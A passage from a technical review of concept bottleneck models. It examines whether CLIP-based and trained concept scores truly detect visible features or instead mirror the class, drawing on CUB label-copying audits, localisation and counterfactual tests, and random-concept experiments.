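Here Aᵢ,ₗ,ₕ(T) is the amount that patch i adds to the score for text T through head h in layer l, and ε collects the remaining terms. For a given head, these amounts form a heat map over the image, and CHILI then works on these heat maps.

1. It smooths each map with a median filter, which replaces every value by the median of its neighbourhood. This removes isolated spikes. Vision transformers are known to store general information about the image in a few patches, and the location of those patches means nothing.
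2. It turns each smoothed map into a mask by keeping the patches above the map's average.
3. It compares the mask with a reference mask that outlines the concept. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the area that either covers. For this step, Kazmierczak and colleagues take one concept that is present in each training image, together with its outline.
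4. It gives every head a weight w, the average of 1 − exp(−α·IoU) over those images. A head whose maps never overlap with the concept gets 0, and the weight rises with the overlap.
5. It multiplies each map by w to get the "object" part and by 1 − w to get the "context" part. The sum of all the object parts becomes the new concept score.

CHILI gives each head a weight that stays the same for every image, and it relies more on heads that usually respond to the right place. It doesn't check whether a beak is visible in a given photograph, so if the beak is hidden and one of these heads responds to the bird's back, that response still counts.

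To test CHILI, Kazmierczak and colleagues returned to the images of the first class and measured how well each score separated those with the concept from those without. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than one without it (0.5 is chance).

| Dataset | AUROC, raw CLIP score | AUROC, CHILI | CBM accuracy, raw CLIP score | CBM accuracy, CHILI |
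|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |

CHILI improves detection on all three datasets, but the starting scores were very low. On ImageNet, the score now ranks a pair of images correctly about six times in ten. On CUB, it is still close to guessing. Locate-then-correct, an earlier method that also adjusts attention heads, does equally well there at 0.532. Part of the shortfall may come from the faulty "absent" sets, which would limit any method.

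CHILI lowers accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points. Kazmierczak and colleagues interpret the tiny drop on CUB as a sign that the model was mainly using information from the bird and its parts. The detection results suggest another explanation. If CHILI's scores still barely depend on whether the feature is visible, they may have kept most of their information about the species, which would also leave accuracy almost unchanged. The small drop is good news only if the concept scores have become much more faithful, and they have improved only slightly.

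### Agreement with expert labels

In a 2022 study of primitive concepts in vision-language models, Yun and colleagues compared CLIP's scores with concept labels from people. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* describes their experiment, in which a label head trained on CLIP's scores did very badly against the true concepts. Scores that follow the class would help explain this result. If the scores for "red beak" and "long tail" both rise for the same species, the label head can use either one equally well, even if the bird has only one of those features.

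In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues measured both class accuracy and concept accuracy. On CUB, with 312 expert-defined concepts, a CLIP-based CBM named the right species 75.84% of the time, but its concept accuracy was 24.43%. On AwA2, an animal dataset with 85 attributes, class accuracy was 90.14% and concept accuracy was 49.02%. On RIVAL, with 18 easier attributes, the figures were 95.63% and 58.85%.

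The very low concept accuracy on CUB is hard to interpret. In the common 112-concept version of the dataset, only about 20% of the concept labels are "yes", so always answering "no" would be right about 80% of the time. Measuring accuracy also requires converting each cosine similarity, such as 0.29, into a "yes" or "no", and the result must depend a good deal on the conversion method.

In one example from Selvaraj and colleagues, CLIP's top concepts for a photograph of an orange and black bird include an orange bill, upper tail, throat, forehead and wing. They conclude that CLIP assigns the bird's main colour to every part. This error is different from following the class, since any orange bird would presumably get the same list. But the cause is similar, because CLIP matches the phrase to the whole picture and not to the bill or the wing. The error also helps the classifier in the same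 way, since overall colour is a good clue to the species.

Debole and colleagues made a broader comparison in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025; journal version 2026). They gave every model the same expert-written concept list, so differences between the models can't be due to a bad list. They tested the models on CUB, CelebA and Shapes3d. The CelebA task is to predict gender in celebrity photographs from 39 other attributes, and the Shapes3d task is to spot a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes.

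Debole and colleagues first checked the annotations that the vision-language models produce. CLIP had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.58 on CUB, 0.58 and 0.65 on CelebA, and about 0.3 for both on Shapes3d. LLaVA, which answers questions about images, did better on CelebA, with about 0.7 for both, and Grounding DINO did better on CUB, with 0.97 and 0.90. All the models did poorly on Shapes3d. The researchers suspect that its artificial images are too unlike the training data, since the models' vocabulary certainly includes the words for colours and shapes.

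They then trained CBMs on these annotations. Label-free CBM predicted classes almost as well as a CBM trained on expert labels, but it predicted concepts much worse. On Shapes3d, its class F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.96, against 0.99 for the CBM trained on expert labels, and its concept score was 0.31, against 0.99. On CUB, its class score was 0.68, against 0.69, and its concept score was 0.25, against 0.91.

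The paper describes its concept measure as the area under the ROC curve, the same measure as the AUROC above. If that is correct, 0.25 would mean that Label-free CBM ranks images the wrong way round most of the time. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.45 for the same kind of model and dataset, roughly what guessing would produce. The older figures look more like the area under a precision-recall curve, where guessing would score about the share of labels that are positive, but neither paper confirms this. The models rank in mostly the same order in both papers, so the main finding still holds.

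People often copy CUB's concept labels from a species to all its photographs, so a "red beak" score that rose for every cardinal would count as correct even when the beak was hidden. A concept AUROC of 0.45 therefore means that Label-free CBM's scores, taken one at a time, don't even reflect which species have which features. Together, the scores still identify the species about as well as a CBM trained on expert labels does, so they contain information about the class, but not in a form that matches the concepts' names. One reason may be that the underlying image network had already learned to classify CUB's birds.

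Debole and colleagues also estimated how much extra class information the scores contain. They sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, and train two linear classifiers on the first ℓ of them, one using the expert labels and one using the model's scores. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's. With k concepts, the leakage score is

LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ max(gapₗ, 0), summed over ℓ = 1, …, k,

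where Z scales the maximum to 1. Label-free CBM got 0.64 on Shapes3d and 0.53 on CelebA, but only 0.01 on CUB. The low value on CUB doesn't clear the model. If expert labels copied from the species already identify the bird almost perfectly, the model's scores have little room to do better, and the gap stays near or below zero.

### Repair with a few human labels

If CLIP's image vectors contain the visible features and only the match with the text is poor, a few human labels should correct much of the error. Two methods use human labels this way.

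Selvaraj and colleagues add a trainable layer to CLIP. The score for every concept becomes the old CLIP similarity plus a correction, which the layer computes from the average of the image's patch features. They train the layer and the label head together on the sum of three losses. The first is the ordinary classification error. The second is the difference between the concept scores and the human labels, for the few images that have labels. The third is a contrastive loss, which spreads the effect to unlabelled images:

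−log [ exp(sim(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)/τ) / Σₘ≠ᵢ exp(sim(Cᵢ, Cₘ)/τ) ]

Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the concept scores of two images of the same class, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant. The sum also includes images of other classes. The loss is low when images of the same class have similar concept scores and images of different classes have different scores.

With labels for 8 to 10 images per class, concept accuracy rose from 24.43% to 63.53% on CUB, from 58.85% to 77.48% on RIVAL and from 49.02% to 81.13% on AwA2. On average, concept accuracy rose by 29.95 points and class accuracy by 3.84. Such a large gain in concept accuracy from so few labels suggests that much of the original error lay in the match between text and image, since the encoder's features were enough to correct it.

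But the contrastive loss encourages concept scores to follow the class rather than what is visible. If one photograph of a cardinal shows the beak and another hides it, the loss is lowest when both get the same concept scores. On CUB, the spread of scores within a class fell from 0.19 to 0.08. For a picture of a chimpanzee, the repaired model's highest-scoring concepts include "fast", "strong" and "smelly". These may well be true of chimpanzees, and they are an improvement on CLIP's "tusks" and "horns", but smell isn't visible in a photograph. The repaired scores describe the species better, but not necessarily the photograph.

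The method in *Concepts Worth Having*, called VH-CBM, drops CLIP's text scores altogether. It keeps only the image vectors and predicts each concept with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a value from nearby labelled examples and also says how uncertain the estimate is. The similarity between two images with vectors z and z′ is

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

so a labelled image has a strong influence on its close neighbours and almost none on distant images. The constants α and ρ are fitted to the data. A linear label head then learns to predict the class from the concept estimates.

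Debole and colleagues started with 40 fully labelled images and added labels in five rounds, using the model's uncertainty to choose which concepts to label. Each round added the equivalent of 60 fully labelled images, bringing the total to 340. The next table compares the model's concept AUROC after the last round with that of the two CLIP-based models and a CBM trained on all the expert labels.

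| Dataset | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VH-CBM, 340 images' worth of labels | CBM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| CUB | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Replacing CLIP with DINOv3, an image model trained without captions, worked about as well and raised the concept F1 score on CUB from 0.82 to 0.89. This supports the view that CLIP's text matching causes most of the error, because a good image model with a few hundred labels works without text matching.

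Shapes3d gives the cleanest measure of how large the original error was. It has only two classes, with or without the red pill, so a model can't infer the background colour or the shapes of the other objects from the class and has to get them from the image. On this dataset, the concept F1 score rose from 0.57 with Label-free CBM to 0.91.

The AUROC of 0.92 on CUB is compatible with scores that still follow the class. There are 340 images' worth of labels for 200 species, or fewer than two labelled photographs per species on average. If photographs of one species lie close together in the embedding space, the Gaussian process can pass a beak label from one cardinal to another whether or not the beak is visible. The resulting scores would be correct when measured against labels copied from the species. Kazmierczak and colleagues' comparison of images with and without the feature would be a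 better check, if people rather than a detector decided which images lack it.

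## When the concept labels used in training are copied from the class

CLIP's errors don't affect a CBM that learns its concepts from human annotations, such as people's answers about whether a bird has a red beak. But on CUB, developers usually overwrite those answers before training so that all photographs of a species have identical concept labels. A probe for "red beak" can then fit its labels perfectly by recognising the species, even if it doesn't detect the beak's colour.

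### One set of labels per species

For each of CUB's 11,788 photographs, a single crowdworker marked 312 attributes as present or absent and rated their certainty in each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). The dataset also includes the positions of 15 body parts.

The crowdworkers weren't bird experts, and their answers were noisy. Koh and colleagues note that some might call a belly red and others rufous, a reddish brown. To clean up the labels, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked as showing black wings, every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. Several later CBM studies use the same procedure. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), it raises performance but can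 harm a model's fairness.

The voted labels are *by-class* labels, and the crowdworkers' original answers are *by-instance* labels. (The knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used have by-instance labels, so two knees with the same grade can have different concepts.)

By-class labels are wrong wherever the bird in a photograph doesn't look typical of its species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions for hidden body parts and for species whose sexes or age groups look different. For example, a female northern cardinal is mostly brown, but if most of the cardinal photographs show males, the majority vote labels her plumage as red.

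### Perfect concept accuracy from a lookup table

The by-class labels form a table K with 200 rows, one per species, and 112 columns, one per concept. A model could predict the species ŷ and output row ŷ of K as its concept scores. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that such a model reaches 100% concept accuracy if it always gets the species right, without detecting any concept.

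It also does well if it sometimes gets the species wrong. Let a be its species accuracy and r the average share of labels that the wrong row has in common with the right one. Its concept accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)·r.

The ordinary network that Koh and colleagues trained on CUB classified species with accuracy a = 0.825. About a fifth of the concept labels are "yes", so two rows of the class-concept table picked at random should agree on at least 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the columns. With r = 0.68, looking up the predicted species in the table gives a concept accuracy of 94.4%. Real mistakes mostly confuse similar species, whose rows agree more often, and r = 0.85 would give 97.4%. The CBMs that Koh and colleagues trained had concept accuracies of 96.6% to 96.9%. Concept accuracy on CUB therefore can't distinguish a model that detects bird parts from one that classifies the species and looks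 up its concepts.

No CBM contains such a table explicitly, but training could easily produce one. If the image features are close to a vector with a 1 for the recognised species and 0 for all the others, a linear concept probe can reproduce the table just by using column j of K as its weights for concept j.

An experiment by Koh and colleagues suggests that CBMs don't simply recognise the species and look up its concepts. The researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, gave each species its own type of place during training, and shuffled the places for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds and the CBMs 48% to 50%. A pure lookup model would recognise species just as the ordinary network does, so it should have done equally badly. Koh and colleagues explain that the CBMs did better because several species share each concept, so the concept appears against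 many backgrounds in training. But the experiment only shows that the concept scores depend less on the background, and they could still depend on the wrong part of the bird.

### How well the copied labels fit the photographs

Saralajew and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for every pair of photograph and concept and found that the labels agree for about 82% of pairs. Among the answers that crowdworkers rated as definite, about 55% of the total, agreement is about 84%.

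By-class labels and crowdworkers' labels conflict because some body parts are out of sight, the vote erases variation within a species, and crowdworkers make mistakes. For example, one crowdworker marked features of the body and tail in a photograph that shows only a bird's head. In 64% to 65% of the conflicts, the crowdworker marked a feature as present while the by-class label is "no". Hidden parts should normally produce the opposite conflict, so they probably explain not much more than a third of the disagreement.

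Saralajew and colleagues infer from the 82% figure that a model can far exceed this concept accuracy only by predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. This doesn't quite follow. Suppose every crow has visible black wings and crowdworkers answer wrongly 18% of the time. The vote would remove their errors, and a probe that used only the wings could match the by-class labels perfectly. The 82% figure limits a faithful probe only to the extent that the conflicts come from the photographs rather than from crowdworkers' errors. Filtering by certainty doesn't separate these two sources, because someone who calls every rufous belly red may be certain each time.

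In the audit, a CBM trained on by-instance labels agreed with the by-class labels 84.1% of the time, but with new by-instance labels only 80.0% of the time. This could be because voting removes noise from the by-class labels, or because the model has learned what each species typically looks like.

By-instance labels can also be used to estimate how well the concepts alone identify a species. By-class labels are useless for this, since each row stands for one species. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the crowdworkers' answers, with no access to the images. The best, a small neural network, got 37.5% of the test birds right, compared with 0.5% for guessing and the more than 70% that CBMs commonly reach on CUB. Using only the definite answers made the results worse.

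Some of that difference is legitimate, because a crowdworker who misjudges a wing gives the classifier a wrong input. An image model can measure the wing's colour directly and in finer gradations than yes or no. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the centre of a reference band rather than a ceiling.

### Class information in the scores

The audit covers two existing models, a jointly trained CBM and a *concept embedding model* (CEM). A CEM computes a score for each concept, but its label head receives a vector for each concept (16 numbers here) instead of the score alone, so it is not strictly a CBM.

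Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted new linear classifiers that predict the species from its concept outputs. They call these classifiers leakage probes, but *readout* is a less confusing name here, since a concept probe is something else. Comparing readouts gives three gaps:

- The *bypass gap* is the model's own accuracy minus the accuracy of a readout from the concept scores. A large gap suggests that the model uses information that the scores don't contain.
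- The *encoding gap* is the accuracy of the readout from the scores minus that of a readout from the same scores rounded to yes or no. It measures how much class information is in the exact values.
- The *embedding gap*, which applies only to the CEM, is the accuracy of a readout from the internal vectors minus that of the readout from the scores.

| Model and labels | Own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | From vectors | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
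|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, by-class | 72.64% | 69.03% | 68.45% | – | 3.61 | 0.58 | – |
| CEM, by-class | 76.91% | 69.68% | 69.54% | 74.98% | 7.23 | 0.14 | 5.30 |
| CBM, by-instance | 58.20% | 57.16% | 52.06% | – | 1.04 | 5.11 | – |
| CEM, by-instance | 67.52% | 52.21% | 38.76% | 68.56% | 15.31 | 13.45 | 16.34 |

The CEM's vectors act as a side channel, and the readout from them recovers nearly all of the model's accuracy. The CBM's 3.61-point gap is harder to interpret because its label head was trained jointly with the rest of the model, while the readout came afterwards. That difference alone might account for the gap.

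A small bypass gap doesn't rule out class-name mirroring. With by-class labels, the CBM's 112 scores identify the species 69% of the time, and rounding them barely lowers that accuracy because a row of yes-or-no labels already works as a code for the species. So *hard concepts*, which restrict every score to yes or no, can't remove this kind of class information.

Saralajew and colleagues checked how closely the CEM's rounded scores match these codes. On average, the scores differed from the nearest species' row in 3.93 of 112 positions, and that row belonged to the correct species 70.5% of the time. By comparison, crowdworkers' answers for an image differ from the row for its species in about 20 positions. A lookup model would produce these results, but any model that fits by-class labels well would produce similar ones.

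The by-instance rows show that copied labels aren't the only cause. Without them, the CBM's scores still identify the species 57% of the time, well above 37.5%. The CBM's joint training may be another cause.

### Smaller image patches

To find out where the class information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that differ in one or two design choices. Each model computes a feature vector zᵢ(u,v) for concept i at every position (u,v) in the image and compares it with a learned concept vector pᵢ. The concept score is the highest cosine similarity at any position:

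sᵢ(x) = max over (u,v) of cos(zᵢ(u,v), pᵢ).

The most important choice was how much of the image each feature vector can depend on. In ResNet50, a standard image network, it can be most or all of the image. BagNet networks restrict it to a square patch, here 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. Even the largest patch covers only about 2% of the image. All the models in the next table used by-class labels, and the last column gives the accuracy of a readout from the frozen scores.

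| Network | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | concepts and class jointly | 70.6% | 55% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in the ResNet50 scores comes from beyond the local patch. This is plausible, but small patches also remove real evidence. They may not show the shape of a beak or the pattern of a wing, a limitation noted in the audit. With 9-pixel patches, concept accuracy is lower than the roughly 80% a model would get by always answering "no", so at least part of the drop from 72% to 16% must come from worse concept detection. Changing the network may also change more than the patch size,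 and Saralajew and colleagues explicitly don't claim to measure exactly how much each cause contributes.

They also point out that the 33-pixel model's 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support. However, the model learned from by-class labels, while the 37.5% comes from by-instance labels. With by-instance labels, the same model's scores identify only 25% of the birds, well below 37.5%.

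The effect of joint training is easier to interpret, because the network and patch size stay the same. Adding the class loss made the concept scores better at identifying species, raising accuracy from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Some of that fall may come from the threshold for marking a concept as present, but the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell, from 0.83 to 0.72.

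The length of the feature vector may also carry class information. An ordinary concept score is a dot product, the lengths of two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. In a standard CBM, the product of the lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, which they take as evidence that length carries class information. That may be true in that model, but length isn't necessary, because the ResNet50 model in the table uses only cosines and 72% of the birds can still be identified from its scores.

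### The head stands in for the rest of the bird

Researchers had suspected for some time that concept scores depend on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The maps highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern", and none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg for "leg color". This happened with both joint and independent training, which use the same by-class labels to train the concept probes.

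Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs, but their other main experiment doesn't depend on saliency maps. They trained CBMs on the knee x-rays with only one concept at a time. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 of a grade, while predictions from the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. A single concept score therefore carried more information about the arthritis grade than the concept's true value did. Copied labels can't explain this result, because the knee labels are by-instance. Like the BagNet comparison, it suggests that joint training is the cause.

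Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the saliency observation into a benchmark. They draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the peak of a concept's saliency map and check whether it contains the right body part. For CBMs of the original design, the box contained the right part only 11.7% to 26.2% of the time across eight image networks. In one photograph, removing the bird's head lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* describes a similar test in which even large masks over the tail barely changed confident predictions about its colour and shape. The paper suggests that the models infer the tail's colour from correlated features such as the colour of the chest.

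The BagNet models don't need saliency maps, because each concept score comes from one identifiable patch. For the 33-pixel model, Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part. They measured this for training with by-class labels and for training with by-instance labels.

| Body part named by the concept | By-class labels | By-instance labels |
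|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With by-class labels, the model predicts body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, probably because a bird's head is very distinctive. If all cardinals have the same labels, a patch that identifies the bird as a cardinal predicts all of those labels, including the ones for wings and tail. By-instance labels vary within a species, so the head alone predicts them less well.

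This is the audit's best evidence about copied labels, because both columns use the same model design. It also shows that a score can still depend on the wrong place when the features are local.

By-instance labels don't completely fix the problem. Tail and leg concepts almost never come from the right place with either kind of label. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts that share a description but refer to different body parts, and checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to the other one. It was closer 51.9% of the time with by-class labels and 56.9% with by-instance labels, where chance is 50%. All these measurements cover only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present and whose body part is visible, so they leave out false alarms.

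### Hiding the part

If a score depends on a body part, hiding that part should lower the score. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that each concept refers to and compared the effect with that of blurring a random area. They tested the 33-pixel BagNet model and the CEM, both trained on by-class labels.

In the BagNet model, blurring the part that a concept describes lowered the concept score by 0.437 on average, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area. In the CEM, the drop was only 0.034, or 0.017 more than for a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a person reading only the concept scores often couldn't tell why.

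The two drops aren't directly comparable because BagNet scores are cosines between −1 and 1, while CEM scores are probabilities between 0 and 1. Dividing each drop by the width of its scale gives 22% and 3.4%, but even that may exaggerate the difference. A CEM computes each probability by applying the logistic function to an unbounded number, and when the probability is near 1, large changes in that number barely change it. For example, if the number falls from 5 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.953. The blur may therefore affect the CEM internally more than the scores show. The comparison with blurring a random area is safer because both drops are on the same scale, and it also shows that blurring the right part has hardly any specific effect on the CEM's score.

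The BagNet model's large average is also only partly reassuring, because blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. This agrees with the localisation result that the scores depend on local evidence, but that evidence is often the head.

### Changing one feature

Researchers can test the lookup argument directly by showing a model a blue jay with a yellow crown. A lookup model will still recognise a blue jay and report a blue crown. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) created 38,400 artificial photographs of this kind, covering 33 CUB species and 32 replacement features.

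Image generators tend to ignore unusual requests, so a prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown mostly produces an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images in parallel, one of the jay and one of another bird with a yellow crown, and closely linked the two processes in the early steps. A vision-language model and human checkers then removed the failed images. People shown the final images identified the new feature 94% of the time.

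The independently trained CBM had a concept accuracy of 96.7% on real CUB photographs. On the altered birds, it detected the new feature 40.8% of the time and still predicted the old one in 48.4% of cases. For the jointly trained CBM, the figures were 34.3% and 46.0%. In the blue jay example, the CBM's output exactly matched the concept labels for blue jays.

Bader and colleagues emphasise that 40.8% is below the 50% that random yes-or-no answers would achieve. That comparison is a little harsh, because most CUB labels are "no" and a model that predicts "no" by default will miss many new features. Predicting the old feature is better evidence of lookup, since it requires a "yes" for something that is no longer there. A pure lookup model that still recognised the species would predict the old feature every time and never the new one. These CBMs fall somewhere between pure lookup and detecting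 the features in the image.

Training on by-instance labels reduced how often the independently trained CBM reported the old feature, from 48.4% of cases to 26.4%, but did not help it detect the new one, which it did in only 32.8%. The model had mostly become more likely to predict that a feature was absent. Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP, which had not been trained on CUB's by-class labels. When choosing among the possible features, the smaller of two CLIP models selected the old one in 26.9% of cases, nearly three times the rate expected by chance.

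## Why random and irrelevant concepts can classify well

A CBM can also classify well with concepts that have nothing to do with its images. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built CBMs for 100 ImageNet classes using random strings, such as "psybxtfoxqxlw", as concepts. The models classified more than 85% of the images correctly, compared with the 1% expected from guessing, even though the strings neither restate class names nor describe visible features. A short piece of algebra explains most of this result.

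### Two linear layers make one

Suppose an image network turns each picture into a vector x of d features. Linear concept probes compute the concept scores Ax, where the matrix A has one row for each of the k concepts. A linear label head B then computes the class scores B(Ax). But

B(Ax) = (BA)x,

so the whole model is a single linear classifier with the weight matrix BA. Adding constants or standardising the concept scores doesn't change this, because both operations only shift and rescale the numbers.

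Row i of BA is a weighted sum of the rows of A, with weights from row i of B. For a direct linear classifier with weight matrix W, a label head B with BA = W therefore exists exactly when every row of W is in the row space of A, the set of all weighted sums of A's rows. If A has d linearly independent rows, which requires at least d concepts, its row space is the whole feature space, and every W has a label head that reproduces it. If the entries of A are random, d concepts are enough with probability 1.

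Here is an example with two features and two concepts, with the matrices written row by row:

A = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], B = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

An image with features (3, 1) gets the concept scores 2·3 + 1 = 7 and 3 + 1 = 4. The label head turns these into 7 − 4 = 3 and −7 + 2·4 = 1, which are the original features. This works for every image, because BA is the identity matrix:

BA = [[2 − 1, 1 − 1], [−2 + 2, −1 + 2]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

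A developer can reproduce another classifier W by using WB as the label head, since (WB)A = W(BA) = W. This works whatever the two concepts are called, whether "red beak" and "long tail" or "magistrate" and "psybxtfoxqxlw".

A linear CBM collapses into a single linear classifier even when its linear probes detect concepts such as red beaks and long tails perfectly. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concept scores are right, though the collapse doesn't show that they are wrong.

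Tapli and colleagues go a little further and conclude that a linear CBM behaves independently of its concept set. That is true only if the concepts span enough of the feature space. Their concept list for CUB has 370 entries, but the underlying ResNet-18 outputs 512 features, so the CBM isn't guaranteed to match an arbitrary W exactly. Long lists can fall short too, because trained probes aren't random matrices. If the probes learn by least squares to predict similarities in a 512-dimensional text space, A has rank at most 512 however many concepts are on the list.

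A sparse label head is another obstacle. The B that reproduces W usually has few or no zeros. If the head may use only five concepts per class, each row of W has to be a weighted sum of just five rows of A, which is rarely possible. Sparsity matters more with hundreds of classes than in the two-class example, where it doesn't have to change any predictions. A head with one weight per class can't produce the identity matrix, but it can use the first concept score for class 1 and 1.5 times the second for class 2. The difference between those class scores is 0.5(x₁ − x₂), so every prediction stays the same.

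### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested the collapse with two irrelevant concept lists. One has 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random lowercase letters. The other has the nouns, adjectives and verbs from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, without near-duplicates. It includes "mancipatio" and "magistrate", but also everyday words like "knowledge" and "enjoy".

The experiments followed the Label-free CBM recipe, but used SAIL, another vision-language model, instead of CLIP. The image network was a ResNet-50. Both irrelevant concept lists gave more than 85% accuracy on the hundred ImageNet classes. Replacing GPT-3's list of relevant concepts with random strings made almost no difference.

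A vision-language model's text encoder assigns even a random string a fixed vector. The similarity between that vector and a photograph is therefore a repeatable measurement of the photograph, though not of any property that has a name. With 2,500 such measurements, more than the 2,048 features in a ResNet-50, there are enough concepts for the algebra to apply.

In practice, a linear CBM doesn't fully match a direct linear classifier. The direct classifier reached 91.30%, and the linear CBM with relevant concepts reached 87.96%. The sparsity penalty on the label head probably explains some of the gap.

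### A non-linear encoder

The proposed remedy is to replace the linear concept probes with a small neural network,

c = A₂ · ReLU(A₁x),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. With this change, random strings cost the model about 25 percentage points on the hundred ImageNet classes, and accuracy varied more from one training run to the next. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts.

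The remaining accuracy is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. According to the supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, the non-linear model in this comparison scores about 85.5% with relevant concepts. A 25-point drop with random strings leaves about 60%, which is sixty times the accuracy of guessing. If predictions depended on what the concepts mean, accuracy with meaningless strings should have been close to 1%.

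The algebra also gives a reason for doubt. The paper's abstract places the non-linear layer between the concepts and the label head, but the method section puts the ReLU inside the concept encoder. The class scores are then

B · A₂ · ReLU(A₁x),

and B and A₂ are still two linear layers in a row. They collapse into one matrix, as before, except that this matrix now acts on the hidden values ReLU(A₁x) instead of the original features. If those hidden values identify the class, the label head can read it from them through meaningless concepts.

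The hidden layer doesn't have to lose information either. Any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so an encoder with twice as many hidden units as features can copy any linear encoder exactly. The architecture therefore permits the bypass, and the 25-point loss must come from what the encoder learns in training.

The irrelevant concepts may have reduced accuracy because the scores for random strings are hard to predict, so the encoder learned them badly. An encoder that predicted SAIL's scores perfectly would give the label head 2,500 different projections of SAIL's image vector, which is probably enough to classify the picture. The variation between training runs would fit this explanation, but Tapli and colleagues don't test it.

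The ReLU also lowers accuracy with relevant concepts. *Distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another, is meant to recover some of that accuracy. While the label head learns the classes, an extra term in its loss function pulls its class scores towards those of the direct linear classifier.

| Concept encoder | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
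| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

Distillation happens after the concept encoder is trained, so it can't add class information to the concept scores. But it trains the label head to use anything in those scores that helps it imitate a classifier without concepts. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their distilled models may encode label information beyond the listed concepts, and leave open whether they do. They also recommend that every CBM study compare relevant with irrelevant concept lists, and propose an entropy measure for judging a list before training.

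### How many random concepts are enough

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already reported this effect in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They trained a linear label head directly on similarity scores from a CLIP model with 512-dimensional image vectors. Their random concepts were combinations of one to five words drawn from the whole English vocabulary. On CUB, 512 random combinations classified birds as well as 512 GPT-3 descriptions. With 256 concepts, the random words did only slightly worse, but with 64 their accuracy fell sharply.

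Another test used phrases made of one to three random colours followed by "wings". These phrases did worse than random words when the list was long and better when it was short. This makes sense because wing colour gives some information about a bird, but hundreds of phrases about it mostly repeat one another.

Any 512 linearly independent text vectors preserve everything in a 512-dimensional image vector. Yan and colleagues suggest that random text vectors do this because they are nearly perpendicular, but the angles between them can be much smaller. In the worked example, the rows of A are only about 18 degrees apart, and the label head still recovers the features exactly. If the rows are nearly parallel, though, the head needs large weights, which magnify small errors in the scores.

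With short lists, the choice of phrases matters a lot. Thirty-two descriptions picked at random from GPT-3's output gave 40.58% accuracy on CUB, while Yan and colleagues reached 60.27% with 32 descriptions chosen by a search. Their method first learns 32 vectors that separate the species well, then picks the description closest to each. This is a sensible way to find useful directions in CLIP's space, but the descriptions are only the nearest available names for those directions.

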